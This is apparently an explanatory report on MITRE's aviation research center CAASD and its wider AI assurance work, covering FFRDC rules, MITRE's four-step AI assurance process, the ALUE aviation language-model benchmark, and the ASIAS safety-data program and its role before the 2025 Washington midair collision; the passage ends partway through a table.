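# MITRE's Aviation Center (CAASD) and MITRE's Wider Work on AI Assurance and Security

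## What is CAASD, and which other parts of MITRE work on AI?

The MITRE Corporation is an American not-for-profit company that does research and engineering for the US government. It runs six research centers, each for one or more federal agencies. One of them, the Center for Advanced Aviation System Development (CAASD), serves the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation and runs the country's air traffic control. Other parts of MITRE work on artificial intelligence in general. They have built a process and a laboratory for AI assurance, by which MITRE means finding, assessing and managing the risks of an AI-enabled system throughout its life. They also maintain ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems and defenses against them, and write proposals for regulating AI.

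Commercial aviation has spent decades learning to manage the risks of complicated technology, and MITRE has worked on air traffic problems since the late 1950s. Its AI work might therefore borrow from its aviation work, and its aviation work might use the AI methods. How much the two can exchange depends on MITRE's structure, who pays for each part, and what the government lets one center share with another.

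### What an FFRDC may and may not do

CAASD is a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), which a private organization runs for a government sponsor under a long-term agreement. The arrangement goes back to the Second World War, when the government needed scientists and engineers but struggled to recruit them under federal pay and hiring rules. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, an overview for the Congressional Research Service, counted 41 such centers sponsored by 12 agencies. Federal research and development funding for these centers exceeded $31 billion in fiscal year 2024.

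Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for government purchasing, an FFRDC must meet a long-term research need that neither the agency's own staff nor ordinary contractors could meet as well. To do this work, it gets unusual access to government and supplier data, some of it sensitive or proprietary, and to government employees and facilities. In exchange, it must work in the public interest, disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor and stay free of organizational conflicts of interest. A company that advised the FAA on which radar to buy while selling radars itself would have such a conflict.

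MITRE's *FFRDCs* (2025) describes the ban on competing with industry as the rule that most sets these centers apart. An FFRDC may not bid against other companies for federal work, except for the contract to run an FFRDC. As Gallo points out, the ban applies to the center but not to the parent organization or the parent's other subsidiaries, so MITRE as a company has more freedom than CAASD does.

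The sponsor and operator also sign a sponsoring agreement, which serves as the center's charter. According to MITRE, every agreement defines the center's mission, repeats the ban on competing, sets the conditions for taking work from other agencies, and provides for an orderly end to the arrangement. The regulation permits work for other agencies only when private companies cannot do it. Before extending an agreement, the sponsor must review whether it still needs the center, whether the center has kept its objectivity and expertise, and whether its management controls costs.

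MITRE (2025) wrote in a fact sheet that government and industry give FFRDCs sensitive information "without fear of improper use or disclosure". MITRE is describing itself here, but the reasoning is sound enough, because an airline risks less by showing its records to an organization that cannot sell a competing product. Outside checks exist, and Gallo cites one from 2019 by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. It found proper conflict-of-interest policies at five defense study centers, but MITRE runs none of them.

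Critics question whether FFRDCs still deserve their privileges. The Professional Services Council, a trade association of government contractors with a stake in the matter, argues that private firms can now do systems engineering as well as FFRDCs can, and without conflicts of interest. This complaint applies largely to MITRE, which operates four of the five centers that the government classes under systems engineering and integration, though CAASD is classed as a research and development laboratory. Critics also worry about "mission creep", the spread of a center into new fields or to new clients. Congress has responded with a yearly cap on staff time at defense centers.

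### The six centers and their sponsors

The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2026), current as of February, shows that MITRE operates six of the 41 centers. MITRE's web page, *R&D Centers*, lists the same six but gives two of them different names. The spending figures below come from Gallo.

| Center | Sponsors | Federally funded R&D, fiscal 2024 |
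|---|---|---|
| National Security Engineering Center | Department of Defense | $1,431.7 million |
| Center for Enterprise Modernization | Treasury and Internal Revenue Service, with Veterans Affairs, Social Security and Commerce | $281.2 million |
| Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute | Department of Homeland Security | $250.3 million |
| CMS Alliance to Modernize Healthcare (MITRE's "Health FFRDC") | Department of Health and Human Services | $248.8 million |
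| CAASD | FAA | $163.8 million |
| National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (MITRE's "National Cybersecurity FFRDC") | National Institute of Standards and Technology | $23.6 million |

The six add up to about $2.4 billion. The corporate profile that MITRE (2026) reissued in January still gives revenue for fiscal 2021, which was $2.1 billion. The years differ, but the figures are close enough that MITRE probably has no other large source of income. CAASD accounts for roughly 7 percent of the $2.4 billion and the defense center for about 60 percent. Aviation is an old but fairly small part of MITRE's business, and a technical group that serves all six sponsors will probably spend far more time on defense problems than on air traffic.

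### CAASD's history and work

MITRE has worked with the FAA since 1959. In 1990 the FAA established CAASD and chose MITRE to run it, and MITRE has been its only operator since. In fiscal 2020 the FAA carried out its comprehensive review of the center and concluded that it still needed it. In January 2022 MITRE announced that the FAA had renewed the contract for nine years, through 2030, with a wider mission. The general regulation sets terms of up to five years, but the CAASD contract falls under the FAA's own purchasing rules, the Acquisition Management System, which probably explains the longer term.

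CAASD gives the FAA analysis, operating concepts and prototypes, but does not manufacture or sell equipment. MITRE's *Center for Integrated Transportation FY23 Annual Report* gives several examples of this work. After a run of serious near-collisions on runways in early 2023, the FAA asked CAASD to review the safety data quickly, and CAASD recommended that the agency rethink the measures it uses to monitor runway risk. CAASD also built a tool that estimates the chance that a proposed drone operation will lead to a collision with crewed aircraft, and FAA safety panels have used it in decisions on real operations. The center's researchers also use a MITRE data platform that produces more than 100 linked analyses a day and covers 13 years of flights in American airspace.

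MITRE's *Shaping the Future of Aerospace* (2025) covers longer-running work on new automation for control towers, a prototype that detects GPS failures and directs pilots to other means of navigation, and the integration of air taxis and supersonic jets. CAASD already uses AI as a tool in some of its aviation work. It has applied machine learning to find errors in the FAA's performance data, and according to Aerospace America's report on a talk by Lesley Weitz, a chief scientist at MITRE, it uses language processing on voice communications at the FAA's Command Center. CAASD is also adding AI-driven alerts to ASIAS, the program in which airlines and government pool safety data.

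Since 2023 CAASD has been part of a larger unit, the Center for Integrated Transportation, which also does road, rail and transit projects for the Department of Transportation, state and local governments, and MITRE's own research program. Kerry Buckley directs both, which puts CAASD and the rest of MITRE's transportation business under one manager. The larger unit is not an FFRDC. People who worry about mission creep have this kind of expansion in mind, although the FAA agreed to a broader mission when it renewed the contract.

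A small 2025 contract shows how an office other than the FAA gets access to CAASD. In its *Notice of Intent to Award a Sole Source Contract* (2025), the Department of Transportation announced that its Office of Aviation Analysis would buy economic and policy studies from MITRE without competition, under the FAA's sponsoring agreement. The department relied on the FAA's 2020 review and did none of its own. It first advertised the work in March 2025 as a five-year effort, but by August it had cut the term to two years, ending in July 2027.

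### Who runs the AI work, and who pays

None of MITRE's general AI efforts belongs to CAASD, and none of the units behind them appears on the government's list of FFRDCs.

The assurance process and the AI Assurance and Discovery Lab, which opened in McLean, Virginia, in March 2024, came out of MITRE Labs. Washington Technology's *MITRE stands up new R&D org* (2020) covered the creation of MITRE Labs, into which MITRE moved its research and development functions and almost half its workforce. By fiscal 2023, MITRE Labs had 16 innovation centers. Mikel Rodriguez, who formerly led MITRE's AI and autonomy center, has since returned to MITRE as a fellow after a period at Google DeepMind. The sponsors of the six FFRDCs pay for such a center's work on FFRDC projects, and the center can also draw on MITRE's independent research program, which the company directs itself.

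A separate team maintains ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). It has worked on AI incident sharing with the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a privately funded MITRE center for research on cyberattacks. Companies with networks and products to defend therefore back part of MITRE's AI security work, while a single government agency backs CAASD.

The policy papers come from the Center for Data-Driven Policy, which MITRE (2022) placed under the executive in charge of corporate strategy as part of a leadership change. The center's AI proposals are therefore MITRE's own, and this structure doesn't make them the FAA's position, even where they cite aviation as a model.

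In *Five Things You Need to Know About FFRDCs*, MITRE says its cybersecurity center, another of its FFRDCs, has worked on security-related malfunctions in machine learning models. That center's sponsor, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, also publishes the main voluntary American framework for managing AI risk.

MITRE's organization has changed in the past two years, and older descriptions of it are going out of date. LayoffTracker's *MITRE Corp* reproduces an official notice of 442 layoffs in McLean, effective June 3, 2025, and ExchangeMonitor's *Wrap Up* (2025) reported the news in April. The figure covers all MITRE staff at that location, where CAASD also has its address, so it doesn't show how many jobs were lost in aviation or AI. In August 2026, MITRE (2026) named a head for a new Center for Engineering and Analysis, whose technical teams serve the sponsors of all its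 FFRDCs. The list of executives on MITRE's *Our Board of Trustees* now includes Douglas Robbins, vice president for a Center for AI, Cyber, and Digital. Charles Clancy, who long headed MITRE Labs, is listed as senior vice president for technology and engineering, and no executive's title mentions MITRE Labs any more. The aviation center's web page, MITRE's *CAASD*, still uses the MITRE Labs name as a label. The assurance work will probably be done in the new AI center from now on. CAASD has kept its director and its place in the structure.

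The same list is somewhat relevant to independence. Rodney Slater, who chairs MITRE's board, is a former Secretary of Transportation, and Michael Huerta, a trustee, is a former head of the FAA. Neither fact breaks a rule, but the sponsor and the operator have close ties.

### How a method can move between centers

People are the best-documented route. According to *Charles Clancy PhD*, a biography on the website of the industry association INSA, MITRE Labs has more than 4,000 staff, who work for all six FFRDCs. An engineer who learned to test a language model on a defense project could use the same technique for the FAA the next month, without any formal transfer. This route is hard to trace from outside because it leaves no record unless someone publishes.

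MITRE also funds its own research, and the aviation side can draw on this money through the Innovation Program, which MITRE uses for research in aviation, aerospace and surface transportation. In October 2023 MITRE (2023) gave Clancy control of the independent research program as well as the technical workforce, so one executive decided both what the company researched on its own account and who did the work. A method funded by MITRE is presumably easier to offer to several sponsors than one that grew out of a single agency's task.

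MITRE also encourages its researchers to publish and to join outside panels, and it describes sharing findings with other agencies and industry as a primary objective of its FFRDCs. Methods also spread through professional conferences. In fiscal 2023 the transportation staff took part in about a dozen, from the Digital Avionics Systems Conference to that of the American Public Transportation Association. Sometimes a sponsor takes part directly, as when the FAA and MITRE released ALUE, a benchmark for testing language models on aerospace tasks.

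In at least one clear case, MITRE has applied aviation safety methods elsewhere. The Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority, which runs the capital's trains and buses, was required to adopt a safety management system, a structured way to set safety policy, assess risks, check that controls work and train staff. MITRE drew on its aviation experience to advise the authority. In 2023 it designed a voluntary program for employees to report hazards, which the authority is now putting into effect, and a common vocabulary for classifying safety and security events. This is good evidence that aviation safety methods are used in other fields, but weaker evidence of exchange between FFRDCs, because the recipient was a local transit agency and the work stayed within MITRE's transportation unit. The work also did not involve AI.

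MITRE also makes a broader claim in the company description that closes its press releases, which credits its staff with a "unique multi-sponsor vantage point". Weitz made a similar point in the talk that Aerospace America covered, and gave acquisition management and agile software development as examples of lessons that pass between centers. Both examples are plausible, but neither concerns AI. Working with several sponsors gives MITRE the opportunity to reuse methods, but evidence that it has done so would need to identify a method, the center where it began and another center that adopted it.

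Several things can stand in the way, most obviously data. Airlines and the FAA have entrusted records to CAASD for particular purposes, and the center can share a technique for finding odd patterns in those records much more easily than the records themselves. A model trained on them falls somewhere in between. MITRE also needs approval from the FAA, its sponsor, before it works with foreign air traffic services. Copyright matters more to outsiders than to MITRE's own staff, because under the FAA contract anyone but the government needs the company's written permission to reuse its annual report. Limits on staff time can also slow things down. Congress caps how much work the defense center can do for the Defense Department, and according to Gallo, officials there say demand already well exceeds the cap, so some projects wait for a later year.

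## How does MITRE's AI assurance process work, and how has it been applied to aviation?

MITRE designed its AI assurance process for any agency and any kind of AI, from a tool that searches policy documents to the flight software of a drone. *AI Assurance* (Robbins, Eris and colleagues) described the process in June 2024, three months after MITRE opened the lab that supports it. The process builds on risk management standards for information security, medical devices and industrial machinery. Aviation standards appear only later, in an example of how someone might use the process.

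Like a conventional safety analysis, MITRE's process looks for ways a system could hurt somebody. It also covers whether the system does its job well, including small harms that only make the system less useful. Robbins and colleagues think it "not particularly useful, or even feasible" to assure AI in general, so a team always assures a particular system for a particular use. This matters most for general-purpose models, whose general risks may be well known when nobody has yet studied the risks of a specific use, such as sorting safety reports.

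### The four steps and the AI Assurance Plan

The main product of the process is the AI Assurance Plan, which a team ideally starts during development and keeps updating for as long as the system is in use. One group of entries covers the management of the assurance work: the tasks, the timetable, the people responsible and the organization's AI policies. Another describes the system, its requirements and its risks. The rest contains instructions for later owners on maintaining the system. Each step of the process fills in certain parts of the plan.

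| Step | What the team does | Parts of the plan it fills |
|---|---|---|
| Discover assurance needs | Breaks down the problem and the proposed AI solution, and looks for ways it could fail or people could misuse it | All the management entries, the description of the system and its uses, and the requirements |
| Characterize and prioritize risks | Estimates how severe and how likely each risk is, and ranks the risks | A first version of the risk assessment |
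| Evaluate risks | Tests the AI alone, within the larger system, with users and in operation | The rest of the risk assessment |
| Manage risks | Reduces, avoids, shares or transfers each risk, then measures what remains | Six protocols for the system's working life, and an updated risk assessment |

Discovery resembles hazard identification in older engineering fields, but the team spends more effort on risks that nobody has listed yet. It studies known problems in similar systems and consults the people whom the system will affect. Every requirement it writes must be testable, so it could set a maximum error rate but could not simply require the system to be "trustworthy".

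The next step uses qualitative estimates from experts, reference works and early tests. How much testing each risk needs depends on these estimates and on the purpose of the testing. Before an agency buys or deploys a system, the team may need to measure the probability of harmful failure under a formal test plan. For an early idea, letting future users try a paper mock-up may be enough.

Some remedies are technical, and others change how people work, for instance by training staff or limiting access to sensitive data. The six protocols cover record-keeping, version control, changes, reported problems, monitoring and testing. The change protocol is especially important for AI because it specifies which alterations to the system or its surroundings require the owner to repeat the process. A model retrained on new data could need a fresh assessment even if the rest of the software stayed the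 same.

The process doesn't end in a pass or a fail, so two agencies could read the same plan and disagree about whether the remaining risk is acceptable. MITRE also offers no scale for matching the rigor of the work to the seriousness of the consequences. Robbins and colleagues acknowledge that such standards are still needed and compare the situation to cybersecurity two decades earlier.

### The lab's tools and the AI Assurance Landscape

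The AI Assurance and Discovery Lab supplies tools for these steps. A discovery protocol guides the first interviews with stakeholders. A searchable knowledge base holds metrics, datasets, methods and pointers to past investigations. It will also include anonymized incidents from the ATLAS community, according to MITRE's executive summary, *AI Assurance* (2024). For language models, engineers can use SIREN, an isolated environment, to build an application and measure how well it retrieves documents and how often it makes things up. Other tools record how people react to an AI system, guide simulated attacks on it, help purchasing staff analyze vendors' replies and provide templates for the plan. MITRE hopes the lab will become a model for a network of sector-specific labs.

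The discovery protocol relies on a kind of checklist that Ward, Stanley and colleagues (2024) compiled from existing frameworks in *The AI Assurance Landscape*. The paper is dated September 2024, and MITRE posted it in May 2025. The checklist groups 66 specific needs into 11 categories: integrity, effectiveness, security, governability, safety, accountability, privacy, interpretability, equity, human empowerment and civility. Some needs are repeated across categories, with transparency alone appearing under seven, so there are closer to 50 distinct ideas.

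Ward and colleagues first identified about 50 documents and chose ten main sources, including the NIST AI RMF, the voluntary federal framework for managing AI risk. They separated concepts that the sources had combined, merged duplicates and defined each concept. Then they sampled the other documents at random until the list of concepts stopped changing. They did this because frameworks use the same words differently. For example, one well-known review treats safety and security as a single theme, while NIST pairs security with resilience and lists safety separately.

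The frameworks in their source list include ones from health care, defense, intelligence and several technology companies, but none from aviation. The closest is guidance from the University of York on machine learning in autonomous systems, which isn't specific to aircraft. The omission is a little surprising, because the European Union Aviation Safety Agency had published guidance on machine learning in 2021 and MITRE gathered its sources in the first half of 2023. It may also have affected the Landscape, which lists only three specific needs for safety (reducing harm, reliability and resilience), fewer than for any other category. An aviation engineer would probably have asked for more, such as a limit on how often a dangerous failure may occur. Ward and colleagues present the Landscape as a supplement to an organization's own framework, so the FAA could add what is missing.

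### Five pilots, none of them in aviation

MITRE tried the process on a policy search tool, a system that recommends courses of action, an augmented reality microscope, a biometric system and a mobile robot for health care. Robbins and colleagues describe these trials as lightweight, rapid investigations and report only the robot trial in detail.

The robot finds a patient's room, measures the patient's vital signs with a camera and enters them in the medical record. The team began the plan, described the system while building it, and then looked for hazards. One hazard that stood out was that the robot might mistake one patient for another, which could put readings in the wrong record and lead to the wrong treatment. The other was that it might get lost, which would do less harm each time but was likely to happen often.

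In response, the engineers redesigned the robot's software so that it could misidentify a patient only after several unlikely and independent failures. They also added a separate positioning system, in effect an indoor GPS, to check the robot's location and keep it from getting lost. Aircraft designers have long relied on independent safeguards too, though MITRE doesn't credit aviation for the idea here.

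New parts can fail in new ways, so the team repeated the process for the completed system and listed 58 risks. It tested them offline, in simulation, on the robot itself and with human participants. The team judged the controls adequate but found components that could still be improved. It wrote the protocols for the robot's working life only as concepts and never put them into effect.

The pilots show that people can carry out the process and learn something useful from it. Stakeholders found the discovery step's report valuable on its own. In one pilot, the designers had not captured enough expert knowledge of the field, a problem that no standard metric in the knowledge base would have revealed. This is a good reason to start with discovery rather than with a list of tests.

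These cases can't show that systems assured this way fail less often than others. MITRE had no comparison group and was judging its own method, and in the robot's case it had also built the system. An outside team might have found different risks. Aviation would depend most heavily on the untested part of the process, because an aircraft can stay in service for decades and have its software changed during that time.

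### The drone example and DO-178C

Robbins and colleagues work through a hypothetical aviation case in which a drone maker uses AI to improve its drones' flight performance and wants the software certified. MITRE kept this example in the executive summary but dropped another about government purchasing, so it evidently considers aviation a good way to demonstrate the process.

The company begins by listing in its plan every regulation, standard and guideline that applies. The two most important are ARP4761 and DO-178C. ARP4761, from the engineering society SAE International, covers the safety assessment of an aircraft and its systems. Engineers consider how each function could fail, rate the consequences, and use methods such as fault trees to estimate whether dangerous combinations of failures are rare enough. DO-178C covers the software, with levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic,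 to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and they must provide more evidence at the more serious levels.

MITRE's own process lacks a scale like this. Aviation has matched rigor to the consequences of failure for decades, and MITRE could have adapted that idea instead of looking to cybersecurity for a parallel.

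Robbins and colleagues say that AI components need new guidelines but don't explain why DO-178C falls short. The difficulty comes from how engineers make these components. In conventional flight software, an engineer can point to the lines of code that level the wings, but a neural network's behavior depends on many numbers set during training, and no single number corresponds to a requirement. Engineers can test every line of the program that runs the network and still learn little about what it will do in weather unlike any in its training data. Some of the evidence therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as showing that the training data cover the conditions in which the drone will fly.

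In the example, regulators work with standards bodies and industry to decide what new rules are needed, and the company records the remaining gaps in its plan. Developers, testers and users then gather evidence through engineering reviews, analysis, simulation and flight tests, and the regulator uses it to certify the system. MITRE's process organizes this work, but others must still decide what evidence is enough for a learned component, which is the hardest part.

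After approval, the regulator monitors whether the drone keeps to the operating rules, such as Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations, which governs small drones. The developer and any outside monitors collect data on safety risks in service, as the plan requires. More generally, MITRE expects users to report incidents and expects monitors to warn the regulator when risks become unacceptable. Part 107 is a slightly awkward choice, because most drones that fly under it need no airworthiness certificate. The example better fits larger drones, or the few small ones that need a certificate to fly over people.

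### Talks with the FAA, and the standards now taking shape

There is some evidence that MITRE has used its approach with the FAA. FedScoop interviewed Miles Thompson, MITRE's AI assurance solutions lead, for *MITRE launches lab to test federal government AI risks*, its article on the lab's opening in March 2024. Thompson said that the FAA and its industry partners had come to MITRE to discuss how DO-178C, a standard that did not address AI or machine learning, might change so that someone could say "this use of AI is still safe".

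Thompson cited these talks as an example of MITRE applying its process with an agency, but the talks Thompson described were about a standard and didn't take an aviation system through the four steps. FedScoop reported no outcome. The FAA couldn't have changed DO-178C by itself, because RTCA, an independent standards body, publishes it and the FAA accepts it as one way to comply with FAA rules. Thompson later reviewed the June 2024 paper, so the drone example may well draw on these talks.

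The FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in July 2024, a month after MITRE's paper. The roadmap distinguishes AI that stays fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in service, and it favors introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses. A fixed model is much easier to assure because the version in service is the one engineers tested. MITRE's protocols for version control and changes would suit this approach because they would govern each replacement of the fixed model.

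SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been drafting a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It addresses the gap in DO-178C more directly than MITRE's process does. If the FAA recognizes it, a manufacturer could follow it to get approval. An AI Assurance Plan is not an FAA-recognized standard, so a manufacturer that wrote one would still have to agree with the FAA on what evidence is enough. Robbins and colleagues don't mention the draft in their drone example, although work on it had begun years earlier.

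### ALUE, CAASD's own test for language models

CAASD has also produced a different kind of assurance tool, the Aerospace Language Understanding Evaluation (ALUE) benchmark, which MITRE (2025) and the FAA introduced in September 2025. The copyright notice in its code repository, MITRE's *ALUE*, names an FAA contract, so this is sponsored work for the agency. MITRE announced the benchmark without mentioning the four-step process or the lab in McLean. ALUE would fit that process's risk evaluation step, and it measures some of the same things as SIREN. Tests of language models naturally overlap, so this doesn't show that one tool was developed from the other.

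Eugene Mangortey and five colleagues described the benchmark in a 2025 paper published by the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA). The benchmark's tasks include spotting hazards, extracting details such as runways from text, and labeling the words in air traffic control messages. The code repository lists four types of task, and the examples below come from its documentation, including MITRE's *Creating Datasets*.

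| Type of task | Example | How ALUE scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | What should a pilot do if the taxiway's guiding lights go out after the aircraft crosses a stop bar? (Hold position and contact air traffic control.) | Share of correct answers |
| Extraction | Find the aircraft's tail number in an accident narrative, or report that there is none | Exact matches and word overlap |
| Summarization | Shorten an account of a flight or an emergency landing | Accuracy and completeness of the individual claims |
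| Answering from retrieved documents | Find the date on which an FAA order took effect | Whether the model found the right passages and answered correctly |

Several of the sample data files are labeled "dummy". An airline that wanted a serious test would probably have to add its own data, which ALUE allows.

The method of scoring matters a good deal. MITRE's *Extractive Question Answering (Extractive QA)* gives two measures for extraction. Exact match counts only answers identical to the reference. The other measure, F1, gives partial credit by combining precision, the share of the model's words that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct words that the model found:

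F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the right answer is "runway 27 left" and the model answers "runway 27 right". Two of the three words match, so precision, recall and F1 are all about 0.67, yet a pilot who acted on the answer would be on the wrong runway. Exact match would score this answer zero, but it would also give zero to an answer with a harmless difference in wording. None of these measures accounts for the possible consequences of an error.

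For summaries and longer answers, ALUE uses a language model as a judge, which breaks the text into separate claims and checks them. This catches errors that a count of matching words would miss, but the judge can also make mistakes. The simplest sample commands in the repository use the same small model, GPT-4o mini, both to answer and to judge. MITRE recommends a separate judge for serious use, to reduce bias.

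Mangortey and colleagues found that structured prompts and worked examples significantly improved the models' performance. Without them, general-purpose models did poorly on aviation tasks and often gave rambling or badly formatted answers. A score therefore applies to a specific combination of model and prompt, and an airline that changes the prompt can't assume the old score still holds. The repository's main page explains how to run the tests but includes no ranking of models.

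*Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026), a separate benchmark of aviation knowledge, tested 44 models on 300 multiple-choice questions about airport ground operations, regulations and related subjects. As of June 29, 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest score, 82.7 percent. Aviation professionals had scored around 95 percent in a small, informal quiz at a conference, so the gap between models and human experts is only a rough estimate, and newer models may have narrowed it. The models did worst on American regulations, which a tool meant to help the FAA would need to know well. They missed 53 percent of those questions on average, compared with 23 percent for ground operations.

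Some of those misses came from two errors in the benchmark's answer key, which Brooker and Hughes found by checking the regulations after nearly all the models chose the same "wrong" answer. Once they had corrected the key, all but one of the models got those questions right. They suspect that a few more entries are faulty. They also warn that models may have seen public test questions during training, which would inflate their scores, so they are holding back a harder set. ALUE's public questions carry the same risk.

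Even a perfect benchmark score wouldn't establish that a model is safe to use, because it doesn't show whether a controller would notice a rare wrong answer or what happens when the model receives a garbled transcript on a busy night. Brooker and Hughes limit their test to business operations that are not safety-critical. MITRE plans to add tasks to ALUE that are closer to cockpit work, such as reading airspace boundaries from charts and finding flap and thrust settings in aircraft manuals. If anyone used a model for such work in flight, the FAA would also need trials with pilots and monitoring of the model in service. MITRE's four-step process provides for both.

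## How did aviation's sharing of safety data become a model for reporting AI incidents?

Airlines hold records that could help their competitors avoid crashes, but they have good reasons to keep them private. A pilot's account of a mistake could embarrass the airline, draw a regulator's attention or be used in a lawsuit. American airlines have still pooled such records since 2007 through ASIAS (Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing), and MITRE has handled the data from the start. In 2024 MITRE set up a scheme for companies to report attacks on their AI systems and accidents involving them, citing ASIAS as a precedent.

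### How ASIAS works

Airlines join voluntarily and contribute confidential data, mainly written safety reports and digital flight records. MITRE's analysts combine these with radar tracks, weather data and air traffic procedures, according to McCollum's article for MITRE's website, *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*. A flight recorder can show that an aircraft turned sharply, but the analysts may need the weather data to learn that a storm was in the way.

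MITRE acts as a neutral, trusted third party. It receives confidential data from several organizations, removes identifying details such as the names in safety reports, and returns only protected, anonymized results. According to the ASIAS website, each contributor still owns its data, and no other participant can see that data directly. Participants may use the results only to find and reduce hazards across the whole system, never to punish anyone.

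An airline can compare its record with an anonymized industry average. Safety teams from government and industry see broader trends and can check whether earlier remedies are working. New concerns come from tips from the field or from machine learning software that looks for patterns in the data. A working group first assesses these concerns, and the most serious can lead to a full study. The safety teams then design remedies, which airlines adopt voluntarily.

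One study examined the cockpit equipment that warns pilots of high ground. Pilots were getting warnings they considered wrong or overcautious, and crews who hear many false alarms may react slowly to a real one. The analysts combined several sources of data and identified conditions that set off warnings when the aircraft was in no danger. The program then worked with safety teams on remedies. McCollum lists these together with the remedies from three other studies (new airspace procedures, redesigned avionics and extra crew training), so it isn't clear which of them dealt with the terrain warnings.

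ASIAS grew from four airlines in October 2007 to 46 by its fifteenth year, when those 46 accounted for over 99 percent of US airline operations. *FAA ASIAS System Report* (2013), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Inspector General, instead counted 11 original members, and 44 airlines by 2013. On either count, nearly all the growth in airlines came in the first six years. Later growth came from other parts of aviation, including business jet operators, flight schools and, from 2020, helicopter operators. By 2022 the program had about 250 partners.

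That year the FAA was planning to modernize ASIAS and move it to a new system that could predict hazards, and MITRE expected its role to change. MITRE's *FY22 Achievements in Aerospace and Transportation* (2023) mentioned the program's evolution as work for 2023. MITRE probably still runs the confidential part, since the program's website describes MITRE as its operating partner and ASIAS's *Copyright Notice* (2025) identifies the site as MITRE's work under an FAA contract. The program is certainly active, since it opened a data analysis competition in June 2026 that runs into 2027.

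The FAA also has its own ASIAS website. In *About ASIAS*, the agency announced a new interface and a plan to close the old site on September 1, 2026. This upgrade could be part of the planned move, but it doesn't show that the FAA has taken over the airlines' confidential records.

### Has ASIAS made flying safer?

MITRE's program manager, Edward Walsh, quoted by McCollum, credits the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) with an 83 percent fall in the risk of dying on an American commercial flight. CAST, a partnership of government and industry founded in 1997, studied the causes of accidents in depth and developed voluntary safety measures. MITRE's publications on ASIAS also mention the fall, but almost none of it can be due to ASIAS.

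*Achieving Global Safety Data Aggregation and Processing* (Mwendwa, 2021), another MITRE publication, dates the fall to 1998 to 2008 and treats CAST as only one contributor, along with better aircraft, better air traffic management and regulation. ASIAS existed for little more than a year of that period and had few members, so it would hardly have had time to find a hazard, agree on a remedy and see airlines adopt it.

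The program's effect since then is hard to measure because fatal airline accidents had already become rare. When the death rate is close to zero, a single crash can change it for years, and nobody can count the crashes a safety program prevented. A better test would measure the hazards themselves, for example by comparing the rate of false terrain warnings before and after a remedy. ASIAS has the data for such comparisons, but McCollum describes the studies and remedies without giving before-and-after figures. The article is therefore stronger evidence that ASIAS finds real problems than that it "transformed" safety.

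### The warnings before the Washington collision

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found that several sets of records had contained evidence of the danger. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy (2026), presented the analysis to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

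| Type of record | What it showed near the airport | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports, searched through ASIAS | 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes, February 2020 to October 2024 | About 18 a year |
| Radar-based data for two helicopter routes | Helicopters within 500 feet of airplanes, January 2018 to February 2025 | 5.6 a month |
| Collision-avoidance instructions picked up by ground receivers | Cockpit systems telling pilots how to avoid another aircraft, April 2023 to March 2025 | About 15 a month |
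| The FAA's automated risk detection system | Airplanes and helicopters within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically, October 2021 to December 2024 | 390 a month |

Aircraft may legally pass that close when pilots can see each other, so not all of the 390 monthly encounters were near-disasters. But they showed how heavily the airport relied on pilots to keep their aircraft apart. ASIAS had access to these proximity data and to collision-avoidance data from ground receivers, but nobody in the program actively monitored either before the accident.

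Other organizations missed the danger for different reasons. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, belonged to ASIAS but had no access to the FAA's radar-based and automated proximity data, and the Army didn't belong to ASIAS. The FAA's air traffic organization had the widest access, and its automated system produced 874 preliminary reports of possible risk around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers classified none as a near midair collision, largely because they looked for broken rules rather than danger.

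Controllers had spotted the problem without a large database. After a near collision in 2013, a group from the airport's tower proposed moving or removing the helicopter route beside the airport. The group later asked the FAA to mark danger areas as "hotspots" on the pilots' chart. The FAA refused, saying in part that hotspots concern traffic on the ground.

In *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the NTSB blamed the FAA for placing the route so close to a runway approach, for failing to review its routes and available data, and for failing to act on recommendations. The board also faulted the helicopter crew's visual separation, the overloaded tower team and the Army's training on altimeter errors. It listed the lack of effective data sharing and analysis as a contributing factor. "The data was there," Homendy said, according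 to Michigan Public's *NTSB blames deep systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington, D.C* (2026).

The probable cause names the FAA and the Army but not MITRE. Still, MITRE has done the program's analysis, so the lack of monitoring is a weakness in a program that MITRE itself presents as a model. It is hard to tell from outside whether MITRE's analysts or the safety teams should have asked for the monitoring.

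The accident also exposed a problem with keeping safety data among a few trusted parties. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that their flights were triggering collision-avoidance instructions in airliners. One operator changed its procedures as soon as it found out. The board therefore recommended that the FAA promptly notify everyone involved in such events and create a public database of close encounters. In its *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027*, the FAA requests money to address the board's report.

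### Fraud, hospitals and cars

MITRE began reusing the ASIAS model long before its AI scheme. Around 2018, MITRE described several programs in which competing or separate organizations gave it their data for joint analysis.

| Field and starting date | Who shares data | What MITRE reports |
|---|---|---|
| Health care fraud, 2012 | Federal and state agencies, law enforcement, private insurers and anti-fraud associations | Savings of hundreds of millions of dollars |
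| Patient safety, 2015 | Three children's hospitals | Predictions of which patients would get worse, and factors linked to medication errors |
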